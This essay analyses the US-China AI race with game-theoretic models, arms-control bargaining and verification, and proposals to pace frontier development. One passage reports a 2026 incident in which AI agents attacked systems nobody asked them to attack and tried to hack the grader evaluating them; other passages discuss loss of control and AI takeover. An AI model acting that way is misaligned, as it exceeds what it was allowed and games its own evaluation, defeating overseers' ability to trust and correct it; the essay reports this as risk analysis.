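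The gap might also narrow if the Chinese government tried harder to close it. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were aiming to use AI throughout the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work. Aschenbrenner expected "extraordinary efforts" from China once its leaders saw what was at stake.

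Parrack thinks the United States can safely slow its research because its most important advantage is in computing power, which he estimates at about nine to one. Even if the two countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several to defend against each Chinese AI attacker. This weakens the claim that a pause always helps whoever is behind, because if both countries paused research but kept using their existing models, the leader would keep its larger supply of chips. Racing at full speed also may not be the fastest course. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

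### Whether a lead would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that being slightly ahead would bring dominance. They suggest that if AI capability came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one just behind it. Military strength may depend mainly on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which better software cannot produce without factories. A rival about to lose could also resort to sabotage or fire missiles at the leader's data centres.

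Supporters of racing can reply that an intelligence explosion would change this. People did most of the AI research behind the gaps of the past few years. Once AI systems do it, a lead of a few months could become a gap of many levels before the rival had time to copy the latest model or build weapons of its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no government would have the advantage. This is a serious reason to fear a race, but it doesn't show that the gap would stay small, and it will not deter a government that is confident it can control what it builds.

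How much these doubts matter depends on how far they reduce the value of winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the racers' version of the game as one in which a state gets 4 from racing alone, 3 from mutual restraint, 2 from mutual racing, and 0 from holding back alone. They then lower the value of racing alone to 3, because a decisive advantage is doubtful, and that of mutual racing to 1, because of its dangers. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that is better whatever the rival does, but with these numbers it is still never worse than restraint. Against a rival that holds back, both choices are worth 3, and against a rival that races, racing is worth 1 and restraint 0. They mean the numbers only as a ranking, but if racing alone ranked below mutual restraint instead of equal to it, the game would be a stag hunt, and each side would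 hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

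## The view that both sides lose by racing

A government can want an AI race stopped without trusting its rival or caring what happens to it, as long as it expects mutual restraint to leave it better off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three risks of a race for the United States: China might overtake it, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of AI altogether. China would count the first as a gain. War and loss of control would harm both sides whoever is ahead, so a deal that made them less likely could benefit both.

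### Dangers that reach the winner

Losing control means that AI systems pursue aims of their own and people can no longer stop or correct them. Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but this doesn't tell them why a system behaves well, and the system may behave differently once it is in use. Racing leaves less time to find out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if the developer will carry on regardless of the results.

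In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. The incident shows that agents can work together against their developers' intentions but not that a race was to blame, although Amodei reports similar, milder incidents across the industry.

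Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power, a state could start a war to stop its rival from getting AI first, a series of disruptions could bring down society, or people could gradually hand over power to AI systems that each do what their users want. Making AI obedient would not remove these dangers. Small risks also add up, so five independent risks of 3% each make a total risk of about 14%.

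The danger of war comes partly from uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) adds that if China thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, which makes those companies' most advanced chips.

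### Turning the racers' assumptions against them

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the racers' two main assumptions, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman then argue that a state would have to get past three dangers to win the race.

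The first risk of racing is war. If China expected American superintelligence to cancel out its nuclear deterrent, it would have reason to attack the project before the Americans finished it. The United States could avoid this if China didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be little need to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres and their power use would be hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be too close for the United States to spare any time for safety.

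Even if the United States avoided war, it could lose control of its own AI. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. AI would probably give a country a decisive lead only if it improved faster than rivals could copy it, which would leave its developers very little time to work out how to control it.

Even if the few people in charge of the system kept control of it, they could use their overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens to stage a coup, so a race to protect American democracy could end it. This risk is a strong reason for American voters to want restraint, but a weaker one for leaders who expect to be in charge of the system themselves, especially in a one-party state.

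A state with an 80% chance of getting past each danger would have only about a 51% chance of getting past all three. Katzke and Futerman therefore model the choice as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each side gets 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from mutual racing, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth. This is why they think a deal could work even if verification were far from perfect.

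The result depends heavily on the 10, and another of their examples shows how a rational government could still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as human extinction, it races, because 10% is less than 20%. It would decide not to race if a treaty cut China's chance below 10%, or if evidence showed that the risk of losing control was above 20%.

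The argument also applies only to people who believe AI could give one side a decisive advantage. A government that wants faster growth or somewhat better weapons can reject it. Katzke and Futerman don't object to seeking a general technological lead. They think arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to work, because AI's military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

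Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the payoffs given earlier in two steps, shown here for either state.

| View of the race | Races alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is also very dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may also not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are both prisoner's dilemmas. Counting the dangers of a race doubles what both sides gain from a deal, from 1 to 2, but each would still do better by breaking it. The temptation to break the deal goes away only in the third row.

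In this table, the dangers lower only the payoff for mutual racing, but a state that races alone can also lose control, which would harm the state that held back too. If this lowers both states' payoffs in the third row by 1, racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth −1, which makes the game a stag hunt. Each side should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. The threshold in Katzke and Futerman's example is much lower, at one-ninth, because they put a much higher value on avoiding a race.

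Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be far worse than domination by a rival, but leave this out of their numbers. If the risk of extinction made it worse for both states to race than for one to hold back alone, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) of the University of Hong Kong also arrive at the stag hunt, but by a different argument. They define a race as a contest over something that only one side can enjoy. AI models don't fit that definition, because anyone can run a model that China's DeepSeek has released without stopping others from using it. Their "stag" is partly the profit from developing AI commercially and partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the threat from the other.

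The idea that both sides can share the benefits of AI fits medicine and safety research much better than military superiority, which only one side can have. Shared benefits are also not enough to make a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. Two countries that could share a new drug might still each want to be first with a new weapon.

### Whether a close race favours a truce

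In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that matched some of the best American ones, and many Americans concluded that the United States had to race harder. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the release gave the two countries a reason to cooperate instead. It compares their situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably run if the opponent has all ten miles to go, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

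Suppose each side values winning the race at 1, losing it at −2 and cancelling it at 0. If the race is even, each side expects −0.5 from racing, so both want to cancel. A side with a 90% chance of winning expects 0.7, so it refuses to cancel. The argument depends on the harm of losing being greater than the benefit of winning. If losing were worth −1, the race would be zero-sum, and neither side would gain on average by cancelling an even race.

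*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a seemingly opposite result, that the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are almost level, because cutting corners on safety could then decide who wins. Both findings can be true. Two evenly matched states have more to gain from a truce, but the truce is also harder to keep, because either state could turn an even chance of winning into a near-certain win by racing on in secret.

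Goldstein and Salib think a truce makes sense even if larger leads in AI bring disproportionately larger advantages. In their example, AI that is 5% better than the rival's brings a 5% advantage, but AI that is 10% better brings 20%, so the first steps ahead are worth the least. But a government that looks ahead will value the first step partly because it leads to the second. Goldstein and Salib answer that a rival can match early investments, which is true only if the rival has enough chips and researchers.

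### Sabotage in place of a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that governments will agree to stop, because armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid and neither side could check that the other was complying. They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain both sides instead. If a rival came close to superintelligence, a state would be in danger whether or not the rival could control it, so the state would act first. It could use insiders or hackers to corrupt training quietly, then openly attack cooling systems or power plants, and finally fire missiles at data centres. Burying the data centres could make construction take three to five times as long, and wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

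Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that expects its rival to sabotage its project has less reason to start one. This deterrence doesn't require a signed agreement, although Hendrycks and colleagues think a formal understanding not to fortify data centres would help.

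Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could buy time but doubt it would last. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, and states might eventually be able to train the most advanced systems without huge data centres. If AI also made networks very hard to hack, missiles might be the only threat left. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, but note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. So far the threat has not visibly discouraged the Trump administration from racing.

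Hendrycks and colleagues also note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. But a government could also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao warns that when two countries distrust each other and their AI systems act quickly, officials may have little time to work out whether a malfunction was deliberate.

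### The calls to slow down in 2026

Some people at the companies that are racing share parts of this view. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and they wrote that every company and country was under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

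Amodei went further in September. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger without the United States losing its lead. Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time.

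In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's use of data centres abroad. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Amodei kept to his position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wanted the United States to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

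Amodei therefore treats loss of control as a shared danger and leadership in AI as a prize that democracies must win. Under his plan, the United States would become safer and stay ahead. China would have to slow down while remaining short of chips, and would gain only a lower risk of catastrophe. That could still be worth accepting if the risk were large enough, but the export controls give China reason to think the United States means to win. Some Western critics thought the plan favoured China. Leavy (2026), for example, in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins.

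Xiao asks for much less than Amodei. Xiao thinks sweeping agreements may be unrealistic because trust is so low, and suggests starting with exchanges on safety testing, exercises that simulate AI failures, and a channel for discussing incidents. The two countries would keep competing over capabilities. These steps could make an accidental war less likely, but they would do little to slow a race towards systems that nobody can control.

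### An uncertain danger and a visible rival

A government can see its rival's laboratories and weapons, but nobody has seen a superintelligence escape human control. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon, who asked how anyone could usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of, and reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. Katzke and Futerman's approach offers a better answer. A decisive advantage is as speculative as a loss of control, so someone who thinks superintelligence could defeat China can't dismiss the danger it poses to its owner as science fiction.

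A government could still believe in both and trust its own engineers. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control if the alternative were falling behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". By contrast, when scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that testing the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

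Aschenbrenner's answer to the danger was for the United States to get far enough ahead that it could slow down for safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that an American government would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would.

The harder objection is that stopping alone can be worse than racing, even if the race is bad for everyone. After a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to reach superintelligence.

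Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, although racing is then the better choice under their final payoffs. They deny that any rival is certain to race, and argue that racing gives a rival reason to race too. In 2025 they saw little government investment in the most advanced systems, while researchers still moved between countries and many companies gave their models away. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear to be racing to superintelligence. But Alibaba's plan shows that at least one large Chinese company wants to build it, and the government could adopt that goal later. American restraint might also encourage China to catch up instead of slowing down.

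These replies support a conditional offer better than stopping first. Katzke and Futerman describe one state promising to hold back as long as the other does, which would give the other a reason to make the same promise. They doubt that any realistic promise could bind a state that thought its survival was at stake, so each side would need a way to check whether the other was keeping its word.

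## The view that the hard part is dividing the gains and enforcing the deal

An agreement between the United States and China could take many forms, although both the supporters of racing and their critics draw payoff tables with a single cell for mutual restraint. The United States would keep its large lead in computing power if both countries stopped adding AI chips, but would give up that lead if both accepted the same ceiling. Each government might prefer either treaty to an unlimited race and still refuse to sign the one that favors its rival.

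Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that in nearly all attempts at cooperation, states have to bargain over which of many agreements to adopt and then stop each other from cheating on it. Political scientists had been asking whether trade, arms control or pollution was a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or some other simple game. Fearon thought this was the wrong question, because such issues usually involve both a bargaining problem and an enforcement problem.

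On this view, rivals could nearly always both gain from a deal, so the possibility of mutual gain isn't enough to produce one. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of its output. In principle, states that arm against each other could instead agree to the outcome that arming would bring and save much of the money, but they rarely do.

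### Bargaining first, then enforcement

Fearon's model has two states and two possible deals. Both states prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. In the bargaining phase, each holds out for its favourite until one gives in, and neither benefits from cooperation in the meantime. In the enforcement phase, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they chose. A state can gain by cheating until the other notices, after which both stop cooperating permanently.

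Suppose sides A and B can choose between two deals. Compared with no deal, the first is worth 6 a year to A and 5 a year to B, and the second is worth 5 a year to A and 6 a year to B. A side that cheats gets 20 a year until the other side finds out, and nothing afterwards. Both sides discount the future at 10% a year, so a permanent income of 5 a year is worth 50 today.

Uneven deals are harder to enforce because the side with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. By cheating, that side gives up an income worth 50 in return for 20 a year until it is detected, so it benefits only if it can cheat for more than 2.9 years. An even split, worth 5.5 a year to each side, would hold even if cheating went undetected for 3.2 years. Any deal is easier to enforce if the sides detect cheating sooner, gain less from it or lose more when cooperation ends.

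If neither deal were enforceable, the two sides would have no reason to bargain seriously. They might still discuss how to improve monitoring, or sign a vague agreement for political reasons.

When both deals are enforceable, each side has a reason to hold out. The better deal is worth 1 a year more than the worse one, or 10 in total, while a side that waits forgoes the 5 a year it could have had by giving in. In the equilibrium with the longest delays, each side is just likely enough to give in that the other does equally well by waiting or conceding. Each would give in after two years on average if the other never did, so the first concession comes after one year on average. Together, the two sides lose an average of 10 from the delay, which is as much as they were fighting over.

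The table shows what happens as the two sides care more about the future, which means that they discount it less.

| Discount rate | Longest undetected cheating that either deal can survive | Average wait for a deal | Chance of a deal within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 years | 6 months | 86% |
| 10% | 2.9 years | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 5.8 years | 2 years | 39% |
| 2% | 14.4 years | 5 years | 18% |

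Earlier theorists stressed that states have less reason to cheat when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon added that they also have more reason to hold out for better terms. At a discount rate of 2%, the better terms are worth 50 instead of 10, but a year's wait still costs only 5. If states expect an institution to last for decades, it may therefore be easier to maintain but harder to set up.

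States should settle faster if a deal will matter only briefly, as when central banks agree to support a currency, or if waiting hurts them more. If the better terms were worth 1 a year more than the worse terms, and the discount rate were 10%, raising each side's loss without a deal from 5 a year to 50 would cut the average wait from a year to about five weeks.

### How far the evidence supports Fearon

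Fearon illustrates the model with cases but doesn't test it statistically. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while each waited for the other to back down over farm subsidies. Russia and Japan have forgone trade and investment for decades because neither will give way over the Kuril Islands. Fearon also interprets the early Cold War arms race as a contest over who would concede first.

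In cases like these, governments argue about terms much more than they worry about cheating. Fearon warns that this is partly a selection effect. Governments that expect a deal to be unenforceable don't start serious negotiations, so researchers who study only negotiations will underrate cheating as an obstacle.

The model's biggest simplification is that there are only two deals, when real negotiators can usually agree on something in between. The usual models with many possible deals predict immediate agreement if each side knows exactly what the other would accept. Governments seldom know this, and one way to convince a rival that you need good terms is to keep it waiting. Some models that include this uncertainty still predict longer delays when states care more about the future, and others predict shorter ones.

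Holding out is also riskier in a larger group, because the others may go ahead without the country that holds out. France and Germany threatened to do this to Britain while negotiating the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared Europe's single market. The United States and China face no such pressure over AI, since a treaty that left out either of them would achieve little.

### Power and the choice between deals

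When neither state in Fearon's model knows how much the other would lose without a deal, the one with less to lose holds out longer and gets the terms it prefers. Krasner (1991) had already argued in *Global Communications and National Power* that power decides such disputes. He studied radio and television broadcasting, radio frequency allocation, telecommunications, and satellite remote sensing of the Earth. Governments in these fields rarely missed deals that would have helped everyone, but they disagreed about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose.

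Two transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with each other, so even a powerful country needs others to respect its frequencies. Before the 1970s, countries agreed on how to allocate them without much conflict. Satellites made the division more contentious, because frequencies and orbital positions went to whoever claimed them first, and poorer countries feared that the best would be gone before they could launch satellites of their own. In 1982 the members of the International Telecommunication Union declared frequencies and the geostationary orbit "limited natural resources" to which countries should have "equitable access", in a passage quoted by Hudson. A conference between 1985 and 1988 then set aside some frequencies and orbital positions.

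In remote sensing, by contrast, countries with satellites needed nobody's agreement, because they could photograph other countries without permission. Krasner found that where power was this uneven and states disagreed on basic principles, they set up no common rules, and the stronger ones had "simply done what they pleased".

Krasner's cases suggest that a weaker state gets a say when the stronger one can't get what it wants alone. If the same is true of AI, China's bargaining position depends partly on what the United States wants. The United States can stay ahead in computing power without China's consent, but it needs that consent to prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

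Power may not explain everything even in Krasner's own field. Peterson (2004), in *Diverging Orbits*, compared two sets of talks, on satellite television and on remote sensing, that took place at about the same time but ended differently. Peterson concluded that governments' preferences depended on how they understood the problem as well as on their interests.

Krasner presented the argument as a correction to the neoliberal institutionalists, who had focused on deterring cheating. Keohane, one of those institutionalists, replied in *Stephen Krasner* (2010) that the two accounts differ in emphasis rather than logic, as Krasner had admitted. Fearon's model supports Keohane, since states have to agree on how to divide the gains and also enforce the deal to benefit from it.

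### Inspections that could help an attacker

A state that fears cheating can ask to send inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections did nothing except reveal cheating, two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With thorough enough inspections, each side would learn of any violation at once and could respond as well as if there had never been a deal. This directly answers Aschenbrenner's fear that a rival would break out of an AI treaty. But it assumes that keeping the treaty doesn't make a state slower to respond, and a government that had let its own AI projects run down might need months to restart them.

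In practice inspectors also learn other things, such as where a country's defences are weak. Inspections must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information to attack or to build up its own arms.

A simplified example shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose that keeping a deal is worth 5 to each side, and that B would get 20 from cheating successfully and nothing if caught. B then complies only if inspectors have at least a 75% chance of catching it. Suppose also that an attack on B would be worth 6 to A if inspections were perfect, and proportionally less if they were weaker. A keeps the deal as long as the chance of detection is below 83%, so a chance between 75% and 83% would work. But if perfect inspections made an attack worth 10, A would prefer to attack whenever the chance of detection was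 above 50%, and no level of inspection would satisfy both requirements.

States can avoid this conflict if they can check compliance from outside, with spies or satellites. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement checked this way a closed deal, and one that needs the inspected state's cooperation an open deal. Their main model lets only one side arm, but they get similar results in an appendix where both can.

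The conflict should be worst for weapons that are small, quick to make or hard to tell apart from civilian goods, because inspectors have to look more closely. It should also be worse in secretive countries and at military sites, where inspectors are more likely to come across other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be much easier to limit than cyber weapons with a similar impact. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to give up the civilian ones. AI seems hard to limit for both reasons. A large data centre is about as easy to spot as a shipyard, but it's difficult to tell from outside whether its chips are being used to design medicines or weapons.

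### Battleships, aircraft and Iraq

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could detect any serious violation. Aircraft were harder to monitor because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military models. France wanted inspections, and British officials thought intrusive ones had worked in Germany after the First World War. But Britain didn't want inspectors to discover what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

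After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to contact plotters. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspecting it would have shown his enemies how to reach him. Saddam and senior officials discussed this danger in private meetings that were recorded. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

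Coe and Vaynman also find the conflict between transparency and security throughout the Cold War, when the superpowers mostly agreed to limits that satellites could check. They calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but not that the problem of inspections caused this spending. Three settings chosen for their variety also can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

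The individual cases can also be read in other ways. Coe and Vaynman think the United States would not have invaded Iraq if Saddam could have safely accepted full inspections, but a government that was already trying to overthrow him may have wanted more than disarmament. Britain was partly worried that its friend France might stop trusting British promises of protection. Officials may blame inspections when they really object to something else. Fearon notes that the American military's complaints about monitoring in the 1970s were often "acceptable cover for not liking the terms of the deal".

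In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) puts more weight on what states want from an agreement, and finds that successful treaties have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and military advantage. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so the desire for an advantage can't by itself explain why there is no deal. This argument holds only if the rival would accept an agreement that left it inferior.

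Coe and Vaynman think a neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether a state had complied, as long as neither side could infiltrate the inspection team. States can also choose what to inspect. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics saw this as a loophole, but access to the bases could also have given the United States targets for an attack, and Iran might have refused any deal that required it.

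### What the other two views leave out

If Fearon is right, the lack of an AI treaty doesn't show that the race is zero-sum. He complains that when states fail to agree, scholars often conclude that there was nothing to gain or that fear of relative gains prevented a deal, when the states may have been holding out for better terms. Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart, because a government that wants to race and one that wants a better offer will both say no.

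Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order that the United States wants to preserve. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, two states with directly opposed aims on the issues they dispute can still both gain by avoiding the expense of arming. An analysis in War on the Rocks also points out that states have reached arms control agreements when relations were tense. Trachtenberg's argument is stronger as a claim about what governments are willing to discuss. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it is worth asking how to enforce one.

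People who think both sides lose by racing could convince both governments of the danger and still not get a treaty. In Fearon's model, a larger shared loss makes states settle faster because they suffer every day they go without a deal. The harm from superintelligence would come later, so a government that expects superintelligence in five years may think it can hold out for better terms for two or three of them, and it may be wrong about how long it has.

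### Gains that change the next bargain

Realists can reply that a deal made now affects which state will be stronger later. In Powell's account, this is why a state may refuse a deal it would benefit from. Fearon accepts that this can block an agreement but describes it as a commitment problem. The state that would become stronger can promise not to use its new strength, but nothing would make it keep the promise.

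The usual remedy for cheating is to stop cooperating with the cheater, but this works badly here because the threat matters less to a state that has grown stronger. In the earlier example, a deal could survive 2.9 years of undetected cheating because the cheater eventually lost the benefits of cooperation. If a cheater in an AI race could win a decisive advantage within a year, the other side would have to discover the cheating and respond before then.

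Fearon doubts that shifts in power block many deals, because the two sides could divide the gains so that neither becomes stronger relative to the other. Fearon says realists have not explained when such a division would be impossible. If the sides fail only because they can't agree on the division, the underlying problem is still bargaining. Grieco answered that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible to expect them to routinely solve this problem through bargaining.

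Fearon is more convincing about most trade deals, since there is little evidence that the United States and Europe feared military threats or economic extortion from each other. Grieco's objection is harder to dismiss for AI, because nobody can say with much confidence which limits would preserve the present balance. A cap on computing power, for example, would help whichever country later found the more efficient algorithms. Fearon concedes that states might reject every possible division of the gains if they were very averse to risk and unsure how a deal would change their relative strength. The two governments could agree to revise the limits if one pulled ahead, but the leader would then have to accept tighter limits when it had the least need to.

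## Whether the prize outweighs the shared danger

Two governments can bargain over the terms of a deal only if each thinks it would gain from one. Supporters of racing and their critics first disagree about whether there is such a gain, because they differ on how much better it is to finish first than second and how much harm a race would do to both sides. Several recent game-theoretic models include both quantities, so they can be used to calculate how large the danger must be before restraint is the better choice.

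### One race, three zones

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries, one of which is certain to develop AGI. Each country chooses either to keep a baseline pace or to accelerate and spend less on reducing risk. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B, because it can still adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. Once AGI arrives, the countries suffer a shared loss c if either of them accelerated.

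Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. If both countries hold back, each expects (10 + 2) / 2 = 6. If only one accelerates, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − c = 7.6 − c, and its slower rival expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 − c = 4.4 − c. If both accelerate, each expects 6 − c.

| Shared loss c | Both hold back | Accelerates alone | Holds back alone | Both accelerate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 6 | Constant-sum |
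| 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 6 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 4 | Stag hunt |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2 | Stag hunt |

When c is 0, the two payoffs add to 12 whatever the countries do. Both benefit from AGI, but a treaty to hold back would leave each with the 6 it already expects from racing, so neither would gain from signing it.

Mutual restraint is worth c more to each country than mutual acceleration, so both gain from it whenever c is above 0. The gain may still be too small to justify a treaty. If c is 0.1 and inspections would lower each side's payoff by 0.2, through spending and exposed secrets, neither should sign. At c = 1, a treaty is worth 1 to each country, but a country that breaks it alone gains another 0.6. The treaty therefore needs inspections that catch cheating and a penalty that outweighs the 0.6.

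The temptation to cheat is 1.6 − c, so it disappears when c reaches 1.6. In general, the threshold is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is the extra chance of winning from accelerating alone multiplied by the difference between first and second place. Above that threshold the game is a stag hunt, and the agreement is mainly needed to reassure each country that the other will hold back. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a country does better by holding back when p is greater than 1.6/c, which is 80% at c = 2 and 40% at c = 4.

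If a rival is certain to race, a country does better by racing too, whatever the value of c. One racer is enough to bring the whole loss on both countries, so a country that holds back gives up 1.6 and prevents none of the loss. Abraham and colleagues mention that two racers might be more dangerous than one. If the second racer added more than 1.6 to the shared loss, a country would be better off holding back even against a rival that is certain to race.

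### Many rounds instead of one

In another version of RAND's game, countries choose their pace again every round, and AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each. Suppose that both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good, and that their pace doesn't affect what they earn from AI before AGI arrives. The first country to accelerate then gets the extra 1.6 only if AGI arrives in that round. With a 10% chance of arrival each round, a shared loss of 0.16 is enough to deter a country from accelerating first.

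Secrecy weakens this protection. At c = 1 and a 10% chance of arrival per round, a deal can survive nine rounds of undetected cheating but not ten. At 40%, it can survive one round but not two. The value of verification therefore depends on whether inspectors would find a violation before the cheater was likely to finish.

The assumption about earnings is generous, because a faster developer will usually have better products to sell. In the example with a 10% chance of arrival, the deal would break down even with immediate detection if both countries earned just 0.1 more per round by racing than by holding back. Both would still be slightly better off under mutual restraint than if both raced, but that benefit would be smaller than what either could gain by cheating.

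In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition. In the basic game, the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each has reason to sabotage the other whatever the other does. Repeated play makes this competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" that come with AGI and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that the threat of sabotage would restrain a race, but in Root's game both countries carry out sabotage and grow less than if they had cooperated. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others. This cooperation supports non-proliferation, and two leading countries could agree to keep AGI from everyone else while still racing each other.

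### When a state would hold back alone

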